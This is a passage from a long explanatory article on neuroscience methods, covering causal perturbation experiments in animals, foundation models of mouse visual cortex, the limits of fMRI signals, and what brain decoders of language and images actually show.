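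Trusel and colleagues used brief flashes of light to excite two brain areas in singing finches. Exciting HVC interrupted the song 87% of the time, and exciting RA, the area through which HVC controls the muscles, interrupted it 92% of the time. By this measure the two areas look alike. But after stimulation of HVC, the birds usually went straight back to the start of the motif, no matter when the flash came. After stimulation of RA, they restarted less often and took longer. This is what one would expect if HVC generates the sequence and RA passes it on.

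The same study corrected an apparent role for Uva, the part of the thalamus that sends input to HVC. Another team had found that stimulating Uva electrically stopped songs at the boundaries between syllables, which suggested that Uva controls when HVC begins the next syllable. When Trusel and colleagues used light to excite only the Uva neurons that connect to HVC, the song stopped in about 1% of trials. When they also excited the surrounding thalamus, it stopped in 91%. This wider stimulation made the birds freeze briefly and blink, even when they were not singing. The neighbouring cells carry visual signals, so the birds may have been reacting to something they seemed to see.

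When researchers silenced Uva, the birds finished the motif they had begun but were less likely to start another. Uva therefore helps to start the motif but does not direct its syllables.

Off-target effects can therefore arise in two ways. The stimulation may reach neighbouring cells, as it did around Uva, or it may reach only the intended cells but disturb other areas through their connections, as the drug did in Nif. More precise targeting reduces only the first problem. Targeting too narrowly can also leave part of an area working, and *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* points out that even a small surviving part can sometimes support some of the behaviour.

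### Silencing one hemisphere or both

Comparing several perturbations can reveal how brain areas work together. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) studied a region at the front of the mouse motor cortex that is active while the animal plans a movement. Mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited briefly, and then licked to the left or right. During the wait, neurons in both hemispheres fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to lick.

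As Hu and colleagues describe the experiment, there were three possible explanations for this activity. One hemisphere might maintain it through its own local connections, both might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. Recovery could also have come from outside this region. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, for instance, presents a model of cortex and thalamus that also predicts recovery after a disturbance. In their simplest forms, these possibilities make different predictions:

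| How the brain keeps the plan | Untouched hemisphere while the other is silent | Silenced hemisphere afterwards | Both hemispheres after both were silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hemisphere keeps its own plan without help | Keeps the plan | Does not recover | Do not recover |
| Each keeps a copy and can restore the other's | Keeps the plan | Recovers | Do not recover |
| Neither can keep the plan alone | Loses the plan | Does not recover | Do not recover |
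| A source outside this region restores it | Keeps the plan | Recovers | Recover |

When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement, which fits the second and fourth rows. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. That result alone fits the first three rows, but the two results together fit only the second. The researchers needed the recordings to reach this conclusion, because counting correct licks alone could not have distinguished a hemisphere that recovered from one that stayed disrupted while the other controlled the tongue.

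Later work by two members of the team showed that the answer differs between mice. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded both hemispheres at once while silencing one. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing between left and right trials had recovered to an average of 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 in undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly 77% of the time, down from 84%.

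In many mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished the plan in the right one, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. In these mice, neither hemisphere recovered well after the left was silenced. The mice had felt the object with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right hemisphere became dominant. The average therefore combines at least two arrangements, and an animal's training influences which one it has.

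The results also don't show that the plan exists only in this part of the cortex. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that briefly disturbing connected parts of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, persistently abolished planning activity in the cortex. Silencing this part of the cortex in both hemispheres may therefore have interrupted a larger loop that the cortex needs to keep the plan. But *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* found that planning activity in the cortex recovered after a disturbance to both sides of the cerebellum.

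### Stimulating chosen neurons

Silencing a whole area affects neurons with very different functions at once. Researchers can now use holograms to split a laser beam into several spots and aim each one at a chosen cell. In tests for *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, the effect was precise to about 15 micrometres, roughly the width of one cell. A microscope described in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* can stimulate selected neurons while recording thousands of others, although only 70% of the targeted cells responded significantly.

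Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, used such a laser to test a model they had fitted to recordings. They studied neurons in the hypothalamus that are active when a male mouse fights or watches other mice fight. The model suggested that some of these neurons form a line attractor, meaning that their activity stays roughly where an input leaves it. The recordings alone could not show whether this persistence arose in the hypothalamus or came from another brain area.

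After removing the fighting mice, the researchers stimulated five of the neurons that the model linked to the line attractor. They repeated the two-second stimulation every 20 seconds. The activity rose with each of the first three pulses and faded slowly between pulses, as the model predicted. Stimulating five neurons that the model linked to faster changes produced only a brief response, after which the activity returned to its earlier position on the line. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups had neither effect.

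The researchers then stimulated neurons one at a time. Exciting a single line-attractor neuron raised the activity of others in its group, even when the analysis excluded cells within 50 micrometres of it, which stray light might have reached. In mice with stronger connections between these neurons, the activity had faded more slowly after the mouse watched a fight (R² = 0.87 across eight mice). This is good evidence that the connections help to sustain the activity, though eight mice are a small sample.

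These experiments test a proposed mechanism more directly than silencing does, because the model predicts a different response for each group of neurons. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a related test in female mice, in which a model fitted to undisturbed activity predicted how activity would develop after brief inhibition.

The feedforward chain that Qian and colleagues simulated also adds up its inputs, so the rising activity does not by itself prove that the hypothalamus contains a line attractor. Vinograd and colleagues' simulations suggest that the neurons excite each other through slow chemical signals lasting about 20 seconds, but the experiment did not identify the chemicals. Stimulating the neurons did not visibly change the mice's behavior, so the results help explain how the activity persists, but not how a mouse uses it when deciding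 whether to fight.

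## Mouse visual cortex: accurate prediction without an explanation

Stimulating chosen neurons tests one proposed mechanism at a time. Other researchers record as much as they can from one part of the brain and train a large neural network to predict the recordings. Such a network can predict how tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to videos the animal has not seen before. In one mouse, researchers have also mapped the wiring in the same piece of brain. The network has helped them find patterns in this wiring, but neuroscientists disagree about whether it brings them closer to explaining how the cortex works.

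### Filming and mapping the same neurons

The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) studied one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, including parts of the primary visual cortex (V1) and three neighbouring visual areas. Researchers showed the mouse natural videos and recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons with calcium imaging over 14 sessions. They then sliced the tissue and imaged it with electron microscopes. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), the resulting map contains about 500 million synapses and the detailed shapes of about 60,000 excitatory neurons. The block holds about 120,000 neurons, so both the recordings and the detailed shapes cover only some of them.

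The slicing ruled out any further experiments on the mouse, so Wang and colleagues wanted a model that could predict how a mapped neuron would have responded to a new image. Each session had produced only 33 to 53 minutes of training data, because the team had to finish all 14 sessions as quickly as possible.

### How the model works

Their network is a foundation model of neural activity, meaning a large neural network trained on recordings from many brains to predict activity in new cases. It is also an encoding model because it predicts activity from the stimulus. It has four parts. The first uses camera images of the mouse's eye to work out how the screen looks from the mouse's point of view. The second takes in running speed and pupil size, which reflect how active and attentive the mouse is.

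The third part, the core, does most of the work. It applies filters that detect patterns in space and time, and it carries information forward from earlier frames. Its output is a set of 512 features at each position in the mouse's view. The fourth part, the readout, combines these features into a prediction for each neuron:

rₙ(t) = Σₖ wₙₖ Fₖ(xₙ, yₙ, t)

Here rₙ(t) is the predicted response of neuron n at time t, Fₖ is the strength of feature k, xₙ and yₙ give the position in the view that the neuron responds to, and wₙₖ is the weight of feature k for that neuron. All the neurons share the core, so the readout needs only 514 numbers per neuron, two for the position and 512 for the weights.

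The researchers trained the core on eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons as the mice watched natural videos. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts for each new mouse. This takes much less data because the core already captures what mouse visual neurons tend to respond to.

The amount of data mattered more than the details of the model's design. Removing the part of the model that tracks the eye lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the part that tracks running and pupil size lowered it by 2.8%.

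### The noise ceiling

A neuron's response varies even when the mouse sees the same clip twice, so researchers have to judge a model's score against the noise ceiling. They estimate the ceiling by showing the same clips several times.

The simplest method treats each response as a signal, which depends only on the clip, plus noise, which is different each time. If the noise in one showing is unrelated to the noise in another, only the signal can make the two sets of responses rise and fall together. Their covariance is therefore an estimate of the signal's variance. Here is an example with invented numbers:

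| Clip | First showing | Second showing | Average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The responses in each showing have a variance of 5, and the covariance between the showings is 3. The signal therefore has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 2. Averaging two showings halves the noise variance to 1, so the averages have a variance of 4, of which 3 is signal. A perfect model would predict the signal exactly, and its correlation with the averages would be

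√(3/4) ≈ 0.87

This is the noise ceiling. The model in the table has a correlation of 0.71 with the averages, and dividing that by the ceiling gives a normalised score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. With ten showings, the noise variance would fall to 0.2 and the ceiling would rise to 0.97. A real experiment also needs far more than four clips, because the estimate of the ceiling is uncertain.

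Wang and colleagues report normalised correlations, which must be squared to give the share of the repeatable variation that a model accounts for. A score of 0.65 therefore corresponds to only about 42%. The ceiling also depends on what counts as noise. If a mouse is alert during one showing and drowsy during the next, the calculation above treats the resulting difference in the neuron's activity as noise, although it has a cause in the brain. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without predicting any of the neuron's activity that is unrelated to the clip.

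### New mice and new kinds of stimuli

The shared core greatly reduced the data needed from each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of video responses, the median neuron's score on new natural videos exceeded 0.65 in all four test mice, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. For the mouse in the MICrONS project, where recordings were short, the core raised the median score from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76, depending on the session. The model therefore accounted for between a third and just over half of the repeatable variation in a typical neuron's responses, which is very good by the standards of the field but leaves a lot unexplained.

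The researchers also tested the model on kinds of stimuli it had not been trained on: still photographs, flashing dots, drifting patches of stripes, moving noise and fields of moving dots. For the striped patches, it scored above 0.55 after only 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while models trained from scratch once again needed more than an hour. This result is stronger evidence than a high score on additional natural videos would be, because new stimuli exposed the shortcuts used by the best forecasting programs in the simulated fish.

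The model also predicted the results of a classic experiment. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges or stripes at one angle. The researchers measured this preferred angle by showing moving noise to living mice, then measured it again by showing the same noise to the model. For the 11% of neurons that the model predicted to be most sharply tuned, the two angles typically differed by 4 degrees. For the 43% that met a looser threshold, they typically differed by 7 degrees.

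### Finding patterns in the wiring

The 512 readout weights summarise what a neuron responds to, and Wang and colleagues call them its "functional barcode". They trained the model without anatomical data, but the barcodes contained information about anatomy. From the barcodes, a simple classifier predicted a neuron's visual area, out of four, with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%) and its cell type, out of 11, with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%).

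The second result might only reflect the classifier detecting depth from image noise, since cell types lie at different depths and microscope images are noisier deeper in the brain. To check this, the researchers gave one classifier only the depth and another both the depth and the barcode. The classifier given both did significantly better.

Other MICrONS researchers then used the barcodes to study connections between neurons. Axons and dendrites, the fibres that send and receive signals, can only form a synapse where they come close together, so nearby neurons are more likely to connect. Wang and colleagues report that the barcodes helped to predict which neurons share a synapse even after accounting for this proximity. So what a neuron responds to is related to which of the neurons within reach it connects with.

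A neuron is invariant if it responds equally strongly to a range of different images, such as the same texture in slightly different positions. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used the model to find that, among excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1, the neuron that receives a synapse tends to be more invariant than the one that sends it. Less invariant neurons also form more synapses. One would expect the first pattern if the receiving neurons became invariant by combining inputs from several less invariant ones. But the pattern is a correlation, and researchers would have to change those inputs to find out whether they produce the invariance.

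### What the model leaves out

The model can help researchers study the wiring, but it does not include connections between neurons. It calculates each neuron's response from the video and the mouse's behaviour, without using the responses of other neurons. Deleting one neuron from the model leaves the predictions for the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse can change the activity of the cells it connects to. So the model cannot predict the results of the experiments that researchers used to identify mechanisms in the crab, the fly and the songbird.

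Even a model with connections could predict a neuron's responses correctly using the wrong mechanism. Suppose a neuron responds to a spot of light moving right across three points, 1, 2 and 3, but not to a spot moving left. In one circuit, the neuron fires when light reaches point 2 just after point 1. In another, it fires whenever light reaches point 2, unless light has just been at point 3, which triggers delayed inhibition. Both circuits respond to every spot moving right and to none moving left, so models based on either would perfectly predict the responses in recordings of moving spots.

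A single flash at point 2 would distinguish the two circuits, because only the second would fire. Testing a model on new kinds of stimuli can therefore rule out some wrong mechanisms, but only those that would respond differently from the real one to the stimuli the researchers chose.

### Testing the scores on known networks

Many researchers use prediction scores to choose between theories of the brain. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. For instance, if networks with feedback connections score higher, a researcher may conclude that the brain relies on feedback. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether such conclusions are justified.

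They first compared the scores of 15 networks on recordings from macaques. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and others were transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image in a single step. Despite these differences, the scores were nearly the same in three of the four visual areas, with standard deviations between 0.016 and 0.023 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the fourth area, V1, networks with a first stage designed to imitate V1 did significantly better.

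Either the networks are equally good models of the cortex, or good and bad models get similar scores. To find out which, Han and colleagues replaced the monkey's brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, much as Jonas and Kording had used a chip. They recorded 3,000 units in each layer of this target network while it processed 3,200 images of objects. They then scored six candidate networks on how well each predicted the activity of those units. One candidate always had the same design as the target, usually trained from different random starting values.

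The usual score comes from a regression. For each target unit, the researchers looked for weights β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where y lists the target unit's response to each image, X contains the candidate's activity for the same images, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to images that were not used for fitting. The method is very flexible, since it can use 6,862 weights to fit a unit's responses to 3,000 images. A candidate can therefore score well if the relevant information is somewhere in its activity, even if it processes images differently from the target.

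The candidate with the right design scored highest for most layers, but for several layers in three of the networks, a candidate with the wrong design did. When the target was ResNet18, a network without feedback connections, the best match for some layers was CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain would have wrongly concluded that the brain used feedback.

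A second common score, centered kernel alignment, uses no fitted weights. It measures whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in another. This score always ranked the right design first, though some wrong designs came close. It did even better when the researchers recorded every unit in each layer instead of 3,000.

Scientists rarely have an exact copy of the system they are studying among their candidate models, so Han and colleagues also ran a test without one. They scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers against three new targets to see whether the scores could be used to identify each target's type. The two types did not differ significantly in 10 layers on the regression score and in 15 on the other score. Someone who tested only a few candidates could easily have picked the wrong type.

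These tests were much easier than any experiment on a brain. The networks had no noise, and the researchers estimate that recordings from real cortex cover the equivalent of at most 200 units per layer. Better models alone will probably not solve the problem. AlexNet, a convolutional network, predicted the macaque recordings at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet that had started from different random values, so a high score is not enough to conclude that a model shares the brain's design.

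### Choosing images that separate the models

Han and colleagues found that natural photographs and realistic objects separated the right design from the wrong ones much better than images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2. They also suggest creating images specifically to tell designs apart. For example, a network that combines distant parts of an image in one step might respond to two far-apart shapes shown together differently from a network with only small filters.

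Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues have since tried a related approach in monkeys. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) starts from the observation that hundreds of different models predict visual responses equally well. The researchers used leading models to generate series of images, each series meant to drive one neuron through 11 firing rates, some far beyond its usual range. They showed the images to monkeys while recording the neurons, and found differences between models that ordinary prediction scores had not revealed. A model that does better on this test gives a better account of what drives a neuron, although a different circuit could still produce the same responses.

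### The dispute over foundation models

These questions became more pressing in 2026 as teams invested in larger models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models of the brain will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or began building such models that year. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it.

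According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions*, Mineault holds that foundation models are creating a shared body of data and tools in which prediction makes it possible to discover mechanisms. The MICrONS results give this view some support. A model that predicts responses well lets researchers run experiments that would be impossible in an animal. A mouse can watch videos for an hour or two, but researchers can show the model millions of images, including ones they thought of years after the mouse died.

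Researchers can also check the most interesting results in living animals. In the study of invariance, they recorded V1 neurons while mice saw 5,100 photographs, then trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to create new images and showed these to the same neurons. Neuroscientists call this kind of experiment an inception loop. They use the model only to choose what to test, and the evidence comes from the mouse's brain.

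One core works for many mice, and The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that such models succeed because brains share patterns of activity, each spread across many neurons. Different animals doing the same task show similar patterns, and researchers can find them in almost any sample of the neurons involved. On this view, comparing the patterns that a model learns from different species, or from healthy and diseased brains, could reveal what those brains have in common.

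Others object that the model is as hard to understand as the brain it imitates. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, acknowledge that Wang and colleagues' model reflects cell types and connections, but argue that this does not show how cortical circuits compute. Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*), "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Serre and Pavlick also point to Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics found that it sometimes predicts accurately without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices.

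An experiment with simulated planets is a clearer test because the right explanation is known. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict them. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to give the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies always reduces the force between them to a quarter. The transformer's answers implied a different law of gravity depending on which part of the data the researchers examined. It had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for the orbits in its training data. Wang and colleagues' model has done better in one respect, since it remained useful for new kinds of stimuli and even for anatomy.

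In *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Chirimuuta draws a broader conclusion from models of the motor cortex and the visual system, arguing that the more accurately such models predict, the less they help scientists understand the brain. An essay in The Transmitter on shared patterns raises a similar worry with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which mapmakers draw a map as large and detailed as their empire and nobody has any use for it.

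This argument is weaker than it appears, because scientists can learn something simple about the brain from a model they don't fully understand. For example, they can learn that neurons in V1 tend to be more invariant than the neurons that send them signals without knowing what each of the 512 features means. The argument is stronger when someone presents the model itself as the explanation. Researchers have therefore begun to study the insides of these models. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends treating AI models much as biologists treat laboratory animals, as systems to perturb and learn from. Any mechanism researchers find this way would still be only a hypothesis about the brain.

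Brunton objects that the models leave out the body, arguing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that brains evolved together with bodies and exist to coordinate their movement. An animal's movements change what it senses next, and the mechanics of its body affect what its brain has to control. The mice in Wang and colleagues' study could run on a treadmill, but they watched the videos passively. The model takes running speed as an input and does not predict how a mouse will move, so it cannot show how the mouse uses what it sees.

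Wang and colleagues propose recording freely moving animals next, and Brunton and collaborators are building a fruit fly model that combines the nervous system with the body. In principle, a foundation model could learn the effects of a body from enough data. According to the essay on shared patterns, this is probably impractical because those effects also depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life history.

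## Human brain scans: what the signal measures and what decoders show

Recording single neurons in people requires brain surgery, so researchers can rarely do it. Most studies of the human brain instead rely on fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. These changes are a slow and ambiguous sign of what neurons are doing, but decoders can now use them to recover the gist of a story while a person listens to it.

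### From synapses to a voxel

Neurons need oxygen to recover from the signals they send and receive. When they become more active, small arteries widen and usually bring in more oxygen than the neurons use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes weakly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen, and it then disturbs the scanner's signal from nearby water. The extra oxygen leaves less haemoglobin in this state, so activity usually strengthens the signal, which researchers call the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

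The scanner gives one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue shown as one point in the image. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* estimates that a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains about 16,000 to 24,000 neurons. Many studies use larger voxels. At the same density, a voxel 3 millimetres on each side contains about 430,000 neurons, plus roughly twice as many supporting cells. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives a similar total of "a million or so brain cells".

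Pooling so many cells can hide what they do. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel fire five more spikes per second when a person sees a face, and the other half fire five fewer. The average firing rate stays the same, so the voxel's signal may not change, even though an electrode in any one of these neurons would record a response to the face.

The signal is also slow. It typically peaks about five seconds after an event, and *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* reports a response width of about three seconds. Two events half a second apart therefore produce one merged response, even if different neurons responded to each one.

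A stronger BOLD signal does not necessarily mean more spikes. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes experiments that recorded electrical activity and the BOLD signal together in the visual cortex of monkeys. The signal tracked the input to an area and the processing within it more closely than it tracked the spikes the area sent out. In some cases the signal stayed just as strong when the neurons did not spike at all.

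Inhibition makes the signal even harder to interpret. In one part of a cat's auditory system, inhibition reduced spiking but increased energy use. But in the monkeys' visual cortex, the BOLD signal and spiking fell together. The signal also depends on how many neurons take part, so a task that relies on a few cells may change it less than a general shift in attention does. Logothetis concludes that these limits come from how brain circuits work, and that better scanners are unlikely to remove them.

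Recent work on mice suggests the same. Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes a study proposing that blood flow reflects how two groups of brain cells interact. The Transmitter reports that the study links blood flow to neurons involved in arousal. If this is also true of people, a task that makes volunteers more alert could change the signal in areas with no specific role in the task.

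### When blood oxygen and oxygen use disagree

The usual reading of fMRI assumes that blood flow changes by more than oxygen use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested this assumption in 40 people, who solved number problems, recalled events from their own lives, did a simple control task or rested. The researchers measured blood flow and estimated what fraction of the oxygen the tissue extracted. They then calculated oxygen use, a sign of neural activity, from the equation

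oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction extracted

Where the number problems raised the signal, the usual interpretation was correct on average. Blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, so the fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood fell by about 3% (1.031/1.065 ≈ 0.97). Where the problems lowered the signal, the researchers found no significant fall in either blood flow or oxygen use.

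Some voxels had a stronger signal during the memory task and a weaker one during the number problems. Compared with the control task, they changed as follows (the last column follows from the two before it):

| Task | BOLD signal | Blood flow | Oxygen use | Fraction extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling events | +0.32% | +5.94% | +3.54% | −2.3% |
| Number problems | −0.29% | −0.47% | +1.68% | +2.2% |

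Oxygen use rose in both tasks, but blood flow rose only in the first. A researcher who saw only the BOLD signal would have concluded that the number problems made these voxels less active.

Across the tasks, the signal and oxygen use moved in opposite directions in about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly. In the preprint, Epp and colleagues report that during the number problems this happened in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. They also found 40% in a second study of ten people, in which they matched voxel sizes across measurements.

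A reply, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, argues that most of these reversals are noise. Estimates of oxygen use vary greatly from person to person, and the original analysis classified each voxel by the sign of the group's median. If oxygen use in a voxel really rises by 1% but the group estimate has a standard error of 4%, the estimate will have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. The reply cites a simulation by Huth (2026), in which moderate noise made about 40% of voxels look reversed even though the signal and oxygen use always moved together.

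The reply reanalyzed data from 38 of the 40 people. In 77.2% of the voxels, the change in oxygen use did not differ significantly from zero, so its direction was uncertain. Where the BOLD signal rose, oxygen use rose significantly in 26% of voxels and fell significantly in 0.4%. Where the signal fell, oxygen use fell significantly in 1.7% and rose significantly in 14.6%.

One of the reply's reviewers pointed out that a non-significant change may be a real absence of change, which would also conflict with the usual reading. Another suggested that the measurements may be biased in voxels with a lot of arterial blood. The 40% figure is therefore doubtful, but both analyses give good reason not to assume that a weaker signal means less activity. A stronger signal is a better guide to oxygen use, but it does not show whether the neurons were spiking, receiving input or inhibiting one another.

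### From an active area back to a thought

Even a perfect measure of activity would leave a problem of interpretation. Researchers often see that an area is active and infer that a person is afraid, say, because earlier studies found the same area active during fear. The psychologist Russell Poldrack (2006) examined this "reverse inference" in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* Its strength depends on how often the area is active when people are not afraid, as Bayes' rule shows:

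P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) P(fear) / [P(active | fear) P(fear) + P(active | no fear) P(no fear)]

Suppose a brain area is active in 80% of tasks that cause fear and 30% of other tasks, and that 20% of all tasks cause fear. Of 100 tasks, 20 cause fear, and the area is active in 16 of them. It is also active in 24 of the other 80. So 16 of the 40 tasks that activate the area cause fear, and seeing the activity raises the probability of fear from 20% to 40%. For the activity to raise it to 90%, the area would have to be active in only about 2% of the other tasks.

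Poldrack used a database of published studies to calculate how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates that a task involves language. The area, which textbooks associate with language, was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons. If the probability that a task involves language is 50% beforehand, activity in the area raises it to 69%. The result depends as much on the starting probability as on the activity, and a database cannot provide a reliable starting probability because it reflects which tasks researchers chose to study.

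Decoders can improve on this by using patterns across thousands of voxels, which can be much more specific than activity in one area. But a decoder's output is still limited to the possibilities its designers gave it. One trained only to distinguish fear from calm will classify an angry person as afraid or calm.

### How a language decoder works

A decoder for continuous speech has to choose among an enormous number of possible sentences. Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth built one in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner. The blood response takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and speech runs at more than two words per second, so over 20 words can affect a single image. The researchers therefore did not try to translate each image directly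 into words.

They first trained an encoding model for each person. GPT-1, an early language model, turned the words of the stories into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context. The encoding model then predicted each voxel's signal with an equation of the form

r(t) = Σ w(d) · s(t − d)

where s(t − d) describes the words the person heard d seconds earlier, and the weights w(d) describe how strongly the voxel responds to each aspect of their meaning after that delay. Summing over several delays allows for the slow blood response.

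To decode a new story, the program works through the recording and builds up many possible texts at once:

1. A separate model estimates from the brain activity when the person heard new words.
2. The language model proposes likely next words for each candidate text.
3. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended text would produce.
4. The program keeps the texts whose predictions best match the recording, and repeats the process for the next words.

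The decoder's text often has the right meaning but the wrong words. When a speaker said they did not have a driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the story, was 92 to 94%, but on a measure of meaning the text matched the story better than chance 72 to 82% of the time. The decoder could also recover some of the meaning of silent films and of stories that the volunteers silently imagined.

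The volunteers had to cooperate both while the decoder was being trained and while it was being used. A decoder trained on other people's scans did little better than chance on a new person. Even a decoder trained on the right person did much worse when that person silently named animals or told another story while listening. Future decoders may need less cooperation. Tang and colleagues also warned that someone could misuse an inaccurate decoder by treating its output as true.

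Tang and Huth (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, reduced the training time for a new person to about an hour of scanning. The new person listened to stories or watched silent films that earlier volunteers had heard or seen. The researchers used this shared material to work out how the new person's activity patterns correspond to the volunteers', then applied a decoder trained on the volunteers. Because silent films were enough, the method might eventually help people who have lost the ability to understand speech. It still requires the person to cooperate for about an hour in the scanner, and it was less accurate than a decoder trained on the person's own data.

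In *Mind captioning*, Tomoyasu Horikawa (2025) decoded descriptions of short videos from viewers' brain activity. The method first predicts a description's numerical features from the activity, then replaces words in a draft until the draft's features match the prediction. Using the finished descriptions, it could identify which of 100 videos a person had watched about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The descriptions remained accurate when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas, so the method was probably turning visual information into language rather than reading sentences that the volunteers had silently composed.

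### How much the language or image model contributes

Fluent output can make a decoder look more accurate than it is. The language model acts as the prior in Bayes' rule, favouring text that is likely before the scan is considered. Tang and colleagues measured its contribution by generating text without any brain data. This text had a word error rate of about 96%, only a few percentage points higher than the decoder's. On one measure of meaning, it scored 0.79 and the decoder scored 0.81. The original story scored 0.88 after translation into Chinese and back, which is a reasonable upper limit for text that keeps the meaning but not the exact words. Adding brain data therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between the score without brain data and that limit. The improvement was statistically reliable, but much smaller than the decoder's best sentences would suggest.

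Other studies have not always made this comparison. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Hyejeong Jo and colleagues examined programs that turn electrical recordings from the scalp into text. Earlier evaluations had often given the programs the correct previous words as they predicted each new one. When Jo and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with random noise, the programs could perform about as well as with real ones.

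Image decoders have a similar problem. Many recent ones use the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. A regression turns the brain activity into numerical features of the photograph or its caption, and an image generator draws a realistic picture from those features. The dataset's photographs fall into a limited number of clusters, and the training and test photographs come from the same ones. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2025), Ken Shirakawa, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues applied such methods to another dataset, whose test images came from categories absent from training, and performance dropped considerably.

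The reason lies partly in the regression. In its common linear forms, the features ŷ that it predicts for a new scan are always a weighted sum of the features yᵢ of the training images:

ŷ = Σ cᵢ yᵢ

The new scan only determines the weights cᵢ. If the training photographs show only pizzas, buses and giraffes, the prediction is some mixture of their features, whatever the person is looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". The image generator then turns the mixture into a convincing photograph, with details that did not come from the brain. The researchers argue that many impressive reconstructions may come mainly from classifying the scan into a familiar category and then generating a plausible picture of that category. More varied training images helped in their simulations.

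A decoder that only picks the right category still extracts real information, but its pictures do not show that the brain stores images in that form or that the method would work for an unfamiliar scene.

### Information the brain may not use

Even when all the information comes from the brain, the brain may not use it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) criticized what they call the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that this is false because a decoder can exploit any difference between patterns, including differences that have no effect on the rest of the brain.

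Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that neuron A fires when a person sees a face, neuron B fires when the person sees a house, and both excite neuron C equally:

| Picture | A | B | Input to C (A + B) | Decoder's measure (A − B) |
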